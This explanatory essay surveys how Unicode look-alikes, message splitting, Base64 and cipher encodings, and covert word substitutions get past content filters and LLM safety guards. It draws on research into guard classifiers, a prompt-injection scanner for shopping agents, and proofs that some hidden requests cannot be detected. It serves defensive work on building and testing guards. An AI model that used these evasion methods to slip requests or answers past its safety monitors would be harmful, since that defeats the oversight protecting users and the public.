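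The table's treatment of ordinary letters is also why the Consortium offers skeletons for comparison only. The table turns the digit "1" into "l", "0" into "O" and "m" into "rn". If an operator replaced each prompt with its skeleton, "10 mangoes" would reach the model as "lO rnangoes". The Consortium warns that a skeleton may mix scripts haphazardly and may change between versions of the table. It compares skeletons to hash codes, which programs use for matching and do not display. A guard can safely use one version of the table to compute skeletons for both the message and the guard's word list, compare them, and discard them.

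Some developers instead use transliteration software, which rewrites other scripts in Latin letters according to their sound. The Cyrillic "р" sounds like an "r", so "рineapple" becomes "rineapple" and still does not match the list. Because the original swap was based on appearance, transliteration restores the word only when each substituted letter also sounds like the Latin letter it resembles, as the Cyrillic "а" does.

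translit's *Adversarial-Text Defense*, the documentation of a tool that maps by appearance, reports a comparison of the two approaches. Tools that map by sound restored about half of the altered texts, and translit restored all of them. The source has an interest in this result, and the test used only 17 Latin–Cyrillic and 19 Greek pairs that were already in Unicode's table. The advantage of mapping by appearance follows from how the two methods work, but the perfect score says nothing about look-alikes that the table lacks.

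### Does the remedy work on prompts?

The argument for borrowing these tools is that browsers faced the same substitution, and comparing skeletons with a list of known names catches much of it. A guard's word list is also a list of known strings, so the operator can compute the skeleton of "pineapple" once, then compute the skeleton of each word in a message and look for a match. Each lookup takes little time, so the length of a prompt is not an obstacle in itself.

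Length matters more for false positives. A domain name gives a test one or two chances to make a mistake, whereas a prompt gives it hundreds. Chrome's all-Cyrillic rule affected about 0.28% of internationalized .com names. If a test wrongly flagged the same share of words, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false flag in a 500-word prompt would be

1 − (1 − 0.0028)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 75%.

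A test for words made entirely of look-alikes would work far worse on Russian prose. The common words "а" (and), "о" (about), "с" (with) and "у" (at) are each a single look-alike letter, so nearly every paragraph would contain a match.

Ordinary writing also mixes scripts. A guard can avoid many false flags by testing each word separately, so that an English sentence may quote a Russian word. But some single words mix scripts too. The Russian "USB-кабель" (USB cable) joins a Latin abbreviation to a Cyrillic noun, and the Consortium's examples of mixed names include "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE". Normalization can also create a mixture. The micro sign in "µm" (micrometre) is a Common character, but NFKC turns it into the Greek letter mu, so the unit then combines Greek with Latin and would fail at levels 2 to 4.

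A registry can refuse names that mix scripts because a customer can choose another name, and a browser can fall back on Punycode, which is ugly but still leads to the right site. A guard that blocks a prompt has no equally mild fallback. It makes more sense for the guard to check a mixed-script word further, and to block the prompt only if the word's skeleton also matches the list.

Skeleton matches produce their own false positives. The Russian "сор" (litter) has the same skeleton as the English "cop". Context can help here, much as the ending of a domain name helps Chrome, because a Cyrillic look-alike of a banned English word is more suspicious in an English sentence than in a Russian one. Context does not help with "modem" and "modern", which share the skeleton "rnodern" because "m" becomes "rn". A list that banned "modem" would also catch "modern" in ordinary English. paultendo notes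 that the developers of Ergo, a chat server, removed this mapping from their nickname checks to reduce false positives. A guard on prose should probably omit it too, although it would then miss the letter pair that got past every browser in the tests by Miao and colleagues.

Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, provide the best measurements of Unicode's tools on ordinary prose. Using the same 1,012 sentences in each of 40 language varieties, they calculated how much hidden data a watermark could store by swapping characters for look-alikes. A character with *k* possible forms can store log₂ *k* bits. They then applied each defence and counted the forms that remained distinct.

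NFKC removed 96% of the compatibility pairs but left 93% of the pairs that cross scripts. A script test at the Highly Restrictive level had nearly the opposite weakness, leaving 94% to 98% of the substitution capacity in Latin, Arabic and East Asian text, mainly because styled letters do not count as mixing scripts. It left only about 65% in the Brahmic scripts of South Asia and the scripts of South-East Asia, because many of the listed look-alikes there come from related scripts. Combining the full skeleton, compatibility mappings and a rule for spaces removed the watermark in every language.

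That last result is weaker evidence for a guard than it appears. The team drew its cross-script look-alikes from the same Unicode table that the skeleton uses, so the skeleton was certain to undo them. The table is also known to be sparse for East Asian and Indic scripts, so a banned Hindi word may be less protected than an English one, even though Hindi has fewer measured look-alikes.

Many guards use a trained classifier or a guard model that scores the whole text rather than comparing it with a list, so the operator has to give it repaired text instead of a skeleton. The table used for the repair needs to change only the look-alikes and leave ordinary letters alone. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) used 47 hand-picked mappings to repair documents from RAID, a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text. Unicode's table, by comparison, has 1,861 mappings to ASCII. The short list covered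 every substitution in the benchmark except one, a Cyrillic look-alike of the capital "I", but only 31% of the documents were restored exactly. The repaired text was still very close to the original, and a word list would have missed only words containing that letter. A single missing mapping rarely affects a short name, but it affects most long documents.

Repair also requires deciding which script to convert look-alike characters to. A table that always maps them to Latin will damage legitimate Russian text. According to translit's documentation, this mapping reduced a classifier trained on Cyrillic text to nearly chance performance, so the tool lets users choose Cyrillic as the target instead. Choosing the target is easy for a message in one language but harder for one that switches between two.

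The most serious difference is that the forger of a domain name has to deceive a reader who expects the real one, so the look-alike must be close. The Consortium therefore built its table without pairs that are always visually distinct at common sizes, and it still concentrates on characters allowed in names. In 2021 it stated that collecting data on "gatekeeper-confusable" strings, which get past automated filters, was not a goal. The current revision no longer contains this statement, but the criteria for the table still favour close resemblance.

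A sender trying to evade a guard needs the reader to understand the message, not to mistake one character for another. Readers can see that the "λ" in "HλLF-LIFE" isn't an "A" and still read the title. Many more characters can therefore serve as substitutes than would pass for the original. translit's developers compared their table with more than 8,000 look-alikes that Deng and colleagues had found by deep learning in 2020, and about 89% of the letters were missing from Unicode's data. They also cite a study of real phishing messages by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which looking characters up in a table restored about 35% of the altered words, while a model that used the surrounding text restored about 96%.

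## How altered characters affect trained moderation systems

A trained classifier scores whatever text it receives instead of checking it against a word list, so "pineаpple" with a Cyrillic "а" still gets a score. That score can be wrong, because the swapped letter changes the tokens it is based on.

### From one letter to different tokens

Suppose a tokenizer normally splits "pineapple" into "pine" and "apple". If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a", the string "apple" no longer occurs, and the tokenizer has to use smaller pieces, perhaps "а", "pp" and "le". Changing one code point therefore removes a token that the classifier had learned to connect with the fruit and leaves pieces that occur in thousands of unrelated words.

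The model then has to rebuild the word from its pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in the language model Llama 2 7B. They took English words that have a token of their own, split each into two pieces, and compared the model's internal state near its last layer with its state for the whole word. The rebuilding starts in the second of 32 layers. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, carries a signal from the first piece to the second, and the next part of the layer combines the two.

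How well the model rebuilds a split word depends on how the word is split. The model rebuilt "folder" well from "fo" and "lder", but largely failed to rebuild "food" from "fo" and "od". When it received "advanced" as "advance" and "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word. Among the fifth of words that the model rebuilt best, the split and whole versions led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the worst fifth.

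Larger models seem to be better at handling text split into single characters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested three models on four question-answering benchmarks with the text split this way. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, whereas Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36. The three models come from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The researchers could identify many of the original words from the models' internal states. Removing that information in the early layers lowered accuracy, so the models were relying on the rebuilt words.

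In both experiments, the letters were correct and only the splits were unusual. A model that receives "pineаpple" must also match the Cyrillic letter to a Latin one, using either similar spellings in its training data or the surrounding letters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models often recover the original character from a look-alike, but most of them failed on one variant of the digit "7" that people can read easily.

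Many moderation classifiers are much smaller than any of these models. RoBERTa is a common starting point, and its standard version has about 125 million parameters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa classifier that detects AI-written text. It caught every unaltered sample, 87% after look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters (about 15 per text), and 59% after they replaced 20%. Replacing 30% made no further difference. This detector relies on the style of a whole passage, whereas a classifier that depends on one offensive word could fail after a single swap.

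### Small classifiers and real tweets

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of change that a reader is unlikely to notice: look-alikes, invisible characters, control characters that reorder displayed text, and control characters that delete it. They explain that a look-alike gives the model either a rarer token, about which it has learned less, or a placeholder used for every string missing from its vocabulary.

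Boucher and colleagues searched for damaging changes with a program that tried many altered versions of each sentence, with at most five changes in each, and kept the most effective. On 250 toxic sentences, look-alike characters, reordering and deletion each degraded a toxicity classifier from IBM, by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the classifier's tokenizer ignored them. The program could query the classifier without limit and see its scores, but its searches were short, and the team expected longer ones to find changes that were even more damaging.

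Their general remedy was to render the text as an image and convert it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the model receives what a person would see. On a translation model, this stopped all the attacks that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used look-alike characters. It also lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because OCR makes mistakes.

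Research in 2025 found that deployed detectors of prompt attacks can also miss altered text.

Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, studied character changes made by people. They took 1,000 tweets from a collection of offensive tweets containing look-alike characters and restored each altered word by hand, yielding 2,433 altered spellings of 982 words. They then inserted these spellings into a second collection of tweets to create 29,846 altered tweets with known originals, which they used to test how well different tools restore text.

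They measured the effect on moderation separately by testing four RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifiers on 700 real tweets containing look-alike characters. The table gives each classifier's F1 score.

| Text the classifier received | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored by a person | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Left as posted | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
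| Restored by GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Restored by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Look-alike characters lowered accuracy by only 8 to 13 points, but accuracy does not reflect most of the damage. The fourth classifier missed 84% of the hateful tweets as posted and 22% of the same tweets after a person had replaced the look-alikes with ordinary characters.

Unicode normalization did not help. On the larger collection, the average similarity to the original tweets (where 1 means identical) was 0.64 before and after NFC, and 0.62 after NFKD. This is unsurprising, because most of the look-alikes were Cyrillic. Two transliteration tools reached 0.77 and 0.78, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.96.

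None of these four conventional tools got any classifier above an F1 of 0.52 on the real tweets, which the first classifier had already reached without repair. The published scores for individual classifiers after NFC look unreliable, because three of the four sets exactly match the scores for unrepaired text, but each is listed under a different classifier. The rows are probably out of order, in which case NFC changed almost nothing.

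Cooper and colleagues used a language model for the repair in two ways. In the better one, which produced the scores in the table, they gave the model a few examples and asked it to replace the look-alikes. In the other, they first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank and asked the model to fill the gaps. This discards the shape of the letter, which is often the best clue to what it stands for. It also removes every letter from the 172 altered spellings made up entirely of look-alikes.

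Safety training can interfere with a language model's repair of altered text. Both models sometimes censored swear words while restoring them, so a word list applied afterward could miss them. With one set of examples, Llama refused to process 95% of the tweets. An operator who uses a language model to clean up text for a guard therefore has to check that it returns offensive words intact.

### Large models and altered Chinese

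If a language model can restore altered text for a small classifier, an LLM judge might handle such text without a separate repair step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Chinese in *SinoGlyphBench*. A sender can alter a Chinese character by splitting it into parts. The character "加" (add), for example, consists of "力" (strength) and "口" (mouth). A sender can write these parts side by side as "力口", which the team calls decomposition, or replace them with similar-looking Japanese characters, "カロ", which is cross-script substitution.

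The team took 980 messages from three existing datasets and labelled each as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too dependent on context to judge. The first two labels count as harmful. They marked the key words that determine each label. For each message and each kind of change, they made one version with altered key words, one with altered background text, and one with both. They compared each model's decision on an altered message with its decision on the original, keeping the prompt and format the same. With 12 general-purpose models, this produced 176,916 pairs of decisions.

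The miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 4.7. Of the messages the models had classified correctly in their original form, they still classified 75.7% correctly after alteration. Accuracy across the four labels fell by only 5.0 points because the models also classified some altered messages correctly after getting the originals wrong.

Many of these decisions were probably uncertain to begin with. Judging from the results for each label, the models were right on only about half of the original messages. Before the human annotators discussed their differences, their agreement was also only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the lost decisions may therefore be due to borderline messages rather than a failure to read the characters.

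Two annotators who saw 572 altered forms without context identified the original character 99.13% of the time. The team had chosen the substitutions by hand and kept only those that looked recoverable, so a high score was likely. The test also used single characters rather than whole messages. The annotators identified every cross-script form, but the published percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms were cross-script.

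Changing the key words did more damage than changing the background:

| Altered part | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering both the key words and the background text raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. The difference between key words and background text barely changed when the team adjusted for the number of altered characters, so it seems to come from which words were altered. However, the models lost 18.4% of their correct decisions even when every key word was intact, so unusual text around a word can apparently change the verdict too. This unusual text also made the models flag more harmless messages, raising the false-positive rate by 4.8 points.

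Wang and colleagues tested two simple remedies on a balanced subset of 157 messages. The first was a prompt that warned the model about deliberate disguises. The second showed the model the message as an image, similar to the OCR defence in *Bad Characters*, except that the model itself read the text. The table shows the average share of correct decisions kept.

| Input | Decomposition | Cross-script substitution |
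|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text, with warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image, with warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The warning added between 1 and 2 points. Images had a larger effect but didn't always help. In the published results for the ten models that accept images, images raised the average share kept from about 76% to 81% for cross-script substitution but lowered it from about 83% to 78% for decomposition. This makes sense because an image hides that a sign is Japanese, while a decomposed character still appears in pieces. For two models from the Intern family, switching from a plain font to a serif font also cut the share kept from 76.5% to 63.3% in one condition.

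The models also had to transcribe each message and write out what they thought it meant, so the team could see where each answer first went wrong. About 25% of the answers had a poor transcription, and another 12% had a good transcription but the wrong meaning. In 33%, the model recovered the message but chose the wrong label. Better reading alone would not fix these labeling errors, and the models' results on the unaltered messages suggest that they would have mislabeled many of the messages even without the altered characters.

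### What separates strong guards from weak ones

Results for individual models can be used to compare three explanations: the model's size, its training, and whether the change affected a key word. The next table shows the share of correct decisions kept when the team altered both key words and background in text, without a warning. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the table also gives the number used.

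| Model | Published parameters (used per token) | Decomposition | Cross-script substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 1 trillion (22 billion) | 51.9% | 43.3% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 35 billion (3 billion) | 82.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32 billion (all) | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 85.6% | 66.7% |
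| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 98.1% | 91.5% |

Size alone does not explain how these models rank. Intern-S1-Pro has about 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-32B but kept far fewer of its correct decisions. Within a family, the more capable version usually did better. For example, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7% on cross-script text, while GPT-5.4 mini kept 48.0%. But the gap between the two DeepSeek models is only a few messages, since each had got roughly 100 of the 157 originals right.

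The evidence that training helps is stronger. Cooper and colleagues also trained their four small classifiers on part of the 700 altered tweets and tested them on the rest. Before this training, the fourth classifier scored 0.43 lower on the altered tweets than on the hand-restored ones. When they trained and tested it on each version separately, the difference was 0.05. The classifier's size had not changed, so size cannot explain the improvement. The improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar spellings, though, because the training and test tweets came from the same collection. New look-alikes appeared in that collection every year from 2009 to 2022.

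Training might also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much better than the other models, but its developer has not published enough about its training data to check. Some of the other models could evidently recover more than they did by default. On fully altered cross-script text, the warning raised GPT-5.5 from 66.7% to 76.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had little room to improve, went from 91.5% to 90.5%.

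Whether a change hits a key word matters less than which model is used as the guard. On average, the models kept about 4 percentage points fewer of their correct decisions when the key words were altered instead of the background. The strongest and weakest models in the table are 48 points apart on cross-script text. Knowing which words were altered helps to predict which messages a guard will misjudge, but a strong guard can cope with altered key words. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 95.3% of its correct decisions when only the key words had cross-script substitutions.

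An operator therefore can't infer a guard's robustness from its parameter count. To test robustness, the operator can take messages the guard already classifies correctly, alter them in several ways, and count how many decisions change.

### What users do after a filter stops them

*Bad Characters* and *SinoGlyphBench* used alterations designed by researchers. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) looked at what people do when a filter blocks their messages. Roblox is a gaming platform popular with children, and its chat filter replaces blocked text with hash signs. The team recorded about 2 million messages from 105,214 users in four games, then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose earlier messages the filter had blocked.

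Players most often responded by spreading the blocked text over several messages. They also reworded sentences, misspelled or abbreviated words, and replaced letters with digits or symbols. If the filter blocked "pineapple", a player might send "pine" and then "apple", or "p1neapple". Some tried one variant after another and commented on which ones got through. This is easy because the hash signs show the sender exactly what the filter caught. The search program in *Bad Characters* automated the same process, with more information than these players had.

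All of these tricks work with an ordinary keyboard, and Unicode's tools do little against them. Normalization leaves "p1neapple" unchanged, and its Unicode skeleton, "plneapple", does not match the list either. Kaushik and colleagues recommend catching such spellings with patterns and approximate string matching, along with regularly updated lists of slang, so that language models can be used mainly for harder cases.

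The study cannot show how often players used look-alikes from other scripts, because the team had to extract the chat from screen recordings with OCR, which would normally turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one. The team also chose users whom the filter had blocked at least seven times, so the results describe persistent offenders rather than players in general. The tweets studied by Cooper and colleagues show that people use Cyrillic look-alikes on at least one other platform.

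For split messages, Kaushik and colleagues recommend judging a window of the conversation instead of one message at a time. Doing this for every user would take a lot of computing power, so they suggest reserving it for users the filter has repeatedly blocked. A chatbot's input guard has the same problem if it checks only the latest message, because the model usually receives the earlier ones too. The guard would pass "pine" and then "apple". Repairing the characters would not help, since neither message has any altered ones.

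## Encoded text and the limits of decoding

A guard can join "pine" and "apple" from successive messages, normalize the characters and check for look-alikes, and still miss "cGluZWFwcGxl", which is "pineapple" in Base64. Every character in that string is an ordinary Latin letter, so Unicode's tools don't reveal the word. To find it, the guard must identify the encoding and reverse it.

### Why encodings have no standard form

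Software can turn a full-width "ｐ" into a plain "p" without knowing who wrote the text, because the mapping is published. The published table covers only some look-alikes, but even these come from a fixed set of fewer than 200,000 characters.

An encoding is a rule that the sender and the reader share. Some rules are public, such as Base64 and URL-encoding, which writes each byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. But a user can also invent a rule and describe it to a language model in one sentence of the prompt. For example, moving each letter three places along the alphabet turns "pineapple" into "slqhdssoh". Simple ciphers that replace letters according to an arbitrary table alone allow 26! different rules, about 4 × 10²⁶.

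An encoded text need not show how it was encoded. The word "pine" is also valid Base64 for the three bytes A6 29 DE, but a guard can discard that reading because those bytes are not valid UTF-8. This check doesn't work for letter shifts, which only turn letters into other letters. If the operator bans "pecan" and the guard tries every shift, it will flag "tiger", which is "pecan" with each letter moved four places forward.

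### Decoding in a loop

A guard can undo the encodings it knows, including several layers of them, with a loop:

1. Judge the text as it arrived.
2. Look for passages that could be in a known encoding, such as long runs of Base64 characters.
3. Decode each passage, and keep the result if it is valid text.
4. Normalize the result and judge it in the same way as the original.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no decoder changes anything, then act on the most severe verdict.

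Suppose someone URL-encodes the first letter of "pineapple" and then puts the whole string into Base64.

| Round | Text | Word list | Decoder that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | JTcwaW5lYXBwbGU= | No match | Base64 |
| 1 | %70ineapple | No match | URL |
| 2 | pineapple | Match | None |

The guard has to check the text at every layer of decoding because a decoder can wrongly decode text that was never encoded and turn a banned word into nonsense. If the guard checked only the last layer, it would miss that word.

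The operator also has to cap the number of decoding rounds and the size of the output. A chain of Base64 layers has to end because each decoding shortens the text by about a quarter. But shifting letters by 13 places twice restores the original text, so a guard that applied this shift in every round would alternate between two texts forever. Decompression can enlarge a file about a thousandfold. Escalating a message that reaches either cap is safer than passing it.

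Some counting shows what the loop gains and where it fails. With *k* known encodings, the number of different chains of up to *d* layers is

*k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ.

Ten encodings can be combined into 1,110 chains of up to three layers, or 111,110 of up to five. The loop needs a decoder only for each of the ten encodings, not for each chain, provided that the guard can recognise the outermost layer each time. If the encodings leave no recognisable mark, the guard has to try all ten decoders on every result, which for three layers means judging up to 1,110 decoded texts for one message. If each of the 1,110 texts had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, a harmless message would be flagged about 67% of the time.

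Encodings missing from the list matter more as chains get longer, because the decoding loop stops at any layer it can't decode. If a model can read 20 encodings and the guard can decode 10 of them, the guard can fully decode half of the single-layer messages but only an eighth of the possible three-layer chains.

The sender has limits too, because the model must undo every layer and still do the task well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks that scattered the request through a longer text and disguised the answer. The model normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, while guessing would give 25%. The loss clearly depends on the disguise, and the team expects attackers to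 find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### What a payment scanner caught

Shopping agents are language models that buy things for people. They read merchants' product descriptions, where a dishonest merchant can put instructions to the agent. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, built a scanner to detect such instructions as part of a defence for Google's Agent Payments Protocol. It combines regular expressions, a comparison with known harmless texts, and a search for structural clues such as the name of a payment-lookup tool. They tested which disguised instructions the scanner caught without a decoder.

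| Disguise | Caught without a decoder |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | Yes |
| Zero-width (invisible) characters | Yes |
| Full-width letters | Yes |
| HTML entities (numeric codes for characters on web pages) | Yes |
| Prose in six languages other than English | Yes |
| Code blocks and comments | Yes |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly |
| Base64 | No |
| URL-encoding | No |

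The pattern may arise because most of the milder disguises left some clues readable, whereas Base64 hides all of them. The results are only yes or no for each disguise, so they don't show how often the scanner would miss, for example, a full-width instruction. Louck and colleagues did not test compound encodings, such as compressed text inside Base64. They recommend the loop described above for those encodings, but had not yet built it.

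They also prove that when a scanner acts on the most severe verdict, adding another check can never turn a block into a miss. The same reasoning applies to adding a decoder, but either addition can still cause more false positives. The scanner blocked none of 1,000 harmless shopping carts but 6 of 50 harmless texts chosen for variety. Two of those six contained code blocks alongside words about payment, and a guard would also find most harmless Base64 in ordinary technical writing.

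Decoding would not have helped the scanner catch reworded instructions. When language models rewrote the malicious instructions using the scanner's verdicts as feedback, the scanner missed 79% of those to alter a cart and 17% of those to look up another customer's payment details. The team therefore uses the scanner only as a secondary check. Its main defence compares the signed cart with the products and prices on display, which doesn't require judging the merchant's wording.

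### Training a guard on transformed text

Instead of writing a decoder for each disguise, a developer can also train a guard on examples in many disguises. A developer who labels "pineapple" as "block" gives the same label to its German translation and to a version in cipher, and hopes the guard will also learn to recognise disguises outside its training data. HaloGuard's developers use transformed examples too, but the most detailed tests come from the AI company Anthropic.

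In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team translates and paraphrases these, applies known evasion techniques, and combines these changes. It then trains two guard models on the results, along with ordinary harmless text to limit false positives.

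The input guard also learns to block requests to set up a code or to disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. It can therefore block a cipher it cannot decode.

The output guard scores the answer after every token and stops the model when the score passes a threshold. It cannot take back a stop, so what matters is the highest score so far. If *s*ₜ is the score after token *t*, training uses

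*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₜ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Starting with the current score keeps the early training stable. Moving to the maximum teaches the guard that one false alarm is enough to ruin a harmless answer.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by paying people to break it. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

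An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, had far smaller drawbacks. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The guarded system blocked 95% of 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations missing from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without guards. This is good evidence that training can generalise beyond a list of known disguises. The guards may perform slightly worse than this result suggests, because the attempts covered only ten underlying questions and the team chose the guards' thresholds using its collection of attempts.

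### When the answer is encoded too

If a user asks about pineapples in an unfamiliar cipher and the model answers in plain English, an output guard can judge the answer without decoding the question. Sharma and colleagues measured this benefit on a sample of prompts from their paid testers. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input guard, and 0.5% with both guards.

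An output guard's advantage shrinks when the user asks for an encoded answer. The guard can decode Base64 from the answer alone, but it needs the prompt to decode some other codes. For example, the user might tell the model to call a pineapple "the lantern", and the answer might explain how to twist the top off the lantern and cut the rest into rings. Without the prompt, the guard has no record that "the lantern" means a pineapple, so the instructions for preparing the fruit look like odd advice about a lantern.

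Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that substitutions of this kind could get past the 2025 design. Testers could also get past it by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text, such as a computer program, and having the model reassemble them. To fix this, the team built an exchange guard, which reads the prompt and the answer together while the model is writing the answer. The exchange guard needed more compute than the original pair, so the team reduced the amount it used in two steps.

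First, they put a smaller guard in front to screen all traffic and escalate suspicious exchanges. Then they replaced that smaller guard with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's own internal activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. In the final system it escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange guard, and the verdict depends on both scores:

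*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(exchange guard).

The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious breach if, on more than five of eight target questions, it obtained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches and test queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
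| Exchange guard | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then exchange guard | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange guard | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange guard alone. The drop in false refusals is smaller than it first appears. The team compares its 0.05% rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but its own rebuilt version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%.

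The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and payments also changed between rounds of testing. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a single method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Expert testers outside the paid programme found such methods against the version with the small guard, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

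General-purpose judges can read some encodings without a decoder. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five LLM judges and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for preset questions instead of writing text. Of the harmful requests it had flagged in English, each of the six judges missed between 8% and 14% in Chinese. Jev missed 10% in Base64, 9% with digits in place of letters, and none with look-alike letters.

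When the judges received exactly the same text again, Jev changed 1.0% of its decisions and the LLM judges changed 4.8% to 8.6%. The Chinese translations may therefore account for only part of the LLM judges' misses. Jev's miss rate on Base64 is well above the 1.0% of decisions it changed on repeated text.

### Could any harmless answer be a code?

These results leave open whether better guards could eventually catch every encoding. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a guard on a model's output cannot. Their main argument has three premises:

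1. If a text is forbidden because of its meaning, any reversible rewriting of it is also forbidden when the recipient knows how to reverse it.
2. The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user describes.
3. The guard sees only the output and does not know which rewritings the recipient can reverse.

The guard must therefore forbid either everything or nothing. Suppose it forbids "pineapple" but permits "umbrella". One reversible rule swaps these two words and leaves all other text unchanged. The model could have applied that rule, so "umbrella" might mean "pineapple" to this recipient. The guard cannot rule this out, so by the first premise it must forbid "umbrella" too. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

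The first premise is hard to reject, because a guard's purpose depends on what the reader understands. The argument is weaker when it concludes that anything that might be a code must be forbidden. That follows only for an operator who will accept no misses. Other operators can consider the probability that "umbrella" is a code, which is usually low.

The user also cannot learn anything new from the swap, because they have to know the forbidden text to specify it. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this and expect attackers to use general methods such as encryption. They describe how a user and a model could agree on a secret key even if a guard read every message between them. But properly encrypted text looks random, and a guard can block it for being unreadable.

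They also concede that the proof does not cover a guard that reads the prompt and the answer together, as an exchange guard does. Two of their other arguments still apply to exchange guards.

One limit concerns guards that must decide whether to permit a program based on what it does. If some behaviours are permitted and others are not, Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program. For instance, a program might print "pineapple" only after a search that may never end. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as the team acknowledges. A guard can still block any program it cannot verify, but it would then block many harmless ones.

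The other argument is that harmless answers can be combined into a harmful one. Even if a guard permitted only the answers "yes" and "no", a user could ask, in separate conversations, whether each bit of a forbidden text is a 1. "Pineapple" has nine letters of eight bits each, so spelling it out would take 72 conversations, and no single answer would reveal the word. A page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations. An input guard could detect the strange questions, and an operator could notice the user's unusual activity. The team therefore recommends treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

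It also describes a much stricter guard that permits only answers from a short list of approved templates. An encrypted text would almost never match a template by accident. But the guard would also block nearly every harmless answer, so the model would lose most of its usefulness.

### A request hidden in an ordinary prompt

Blocking unreadable text fails if the encoded message reads like normal prose. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a sender can achieve this under certain conditions. For input guards, the premises are:

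1. There are many different innocent prompts, and a useful guard has to accept nearly all of them.
2. The guard is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings.
3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing to solve, even with many computers working at once.
4. The model is one that someone has built to look for such puzzles in its prompts, solve them and obey the requests inside.

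Under these premises, a sender can produce harmful prompts that no such guard can tell from innocent ones.

The puzzle in their proof uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the result of the last, so extra computers don't help. Someone who knows the primes *p* and *q* can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

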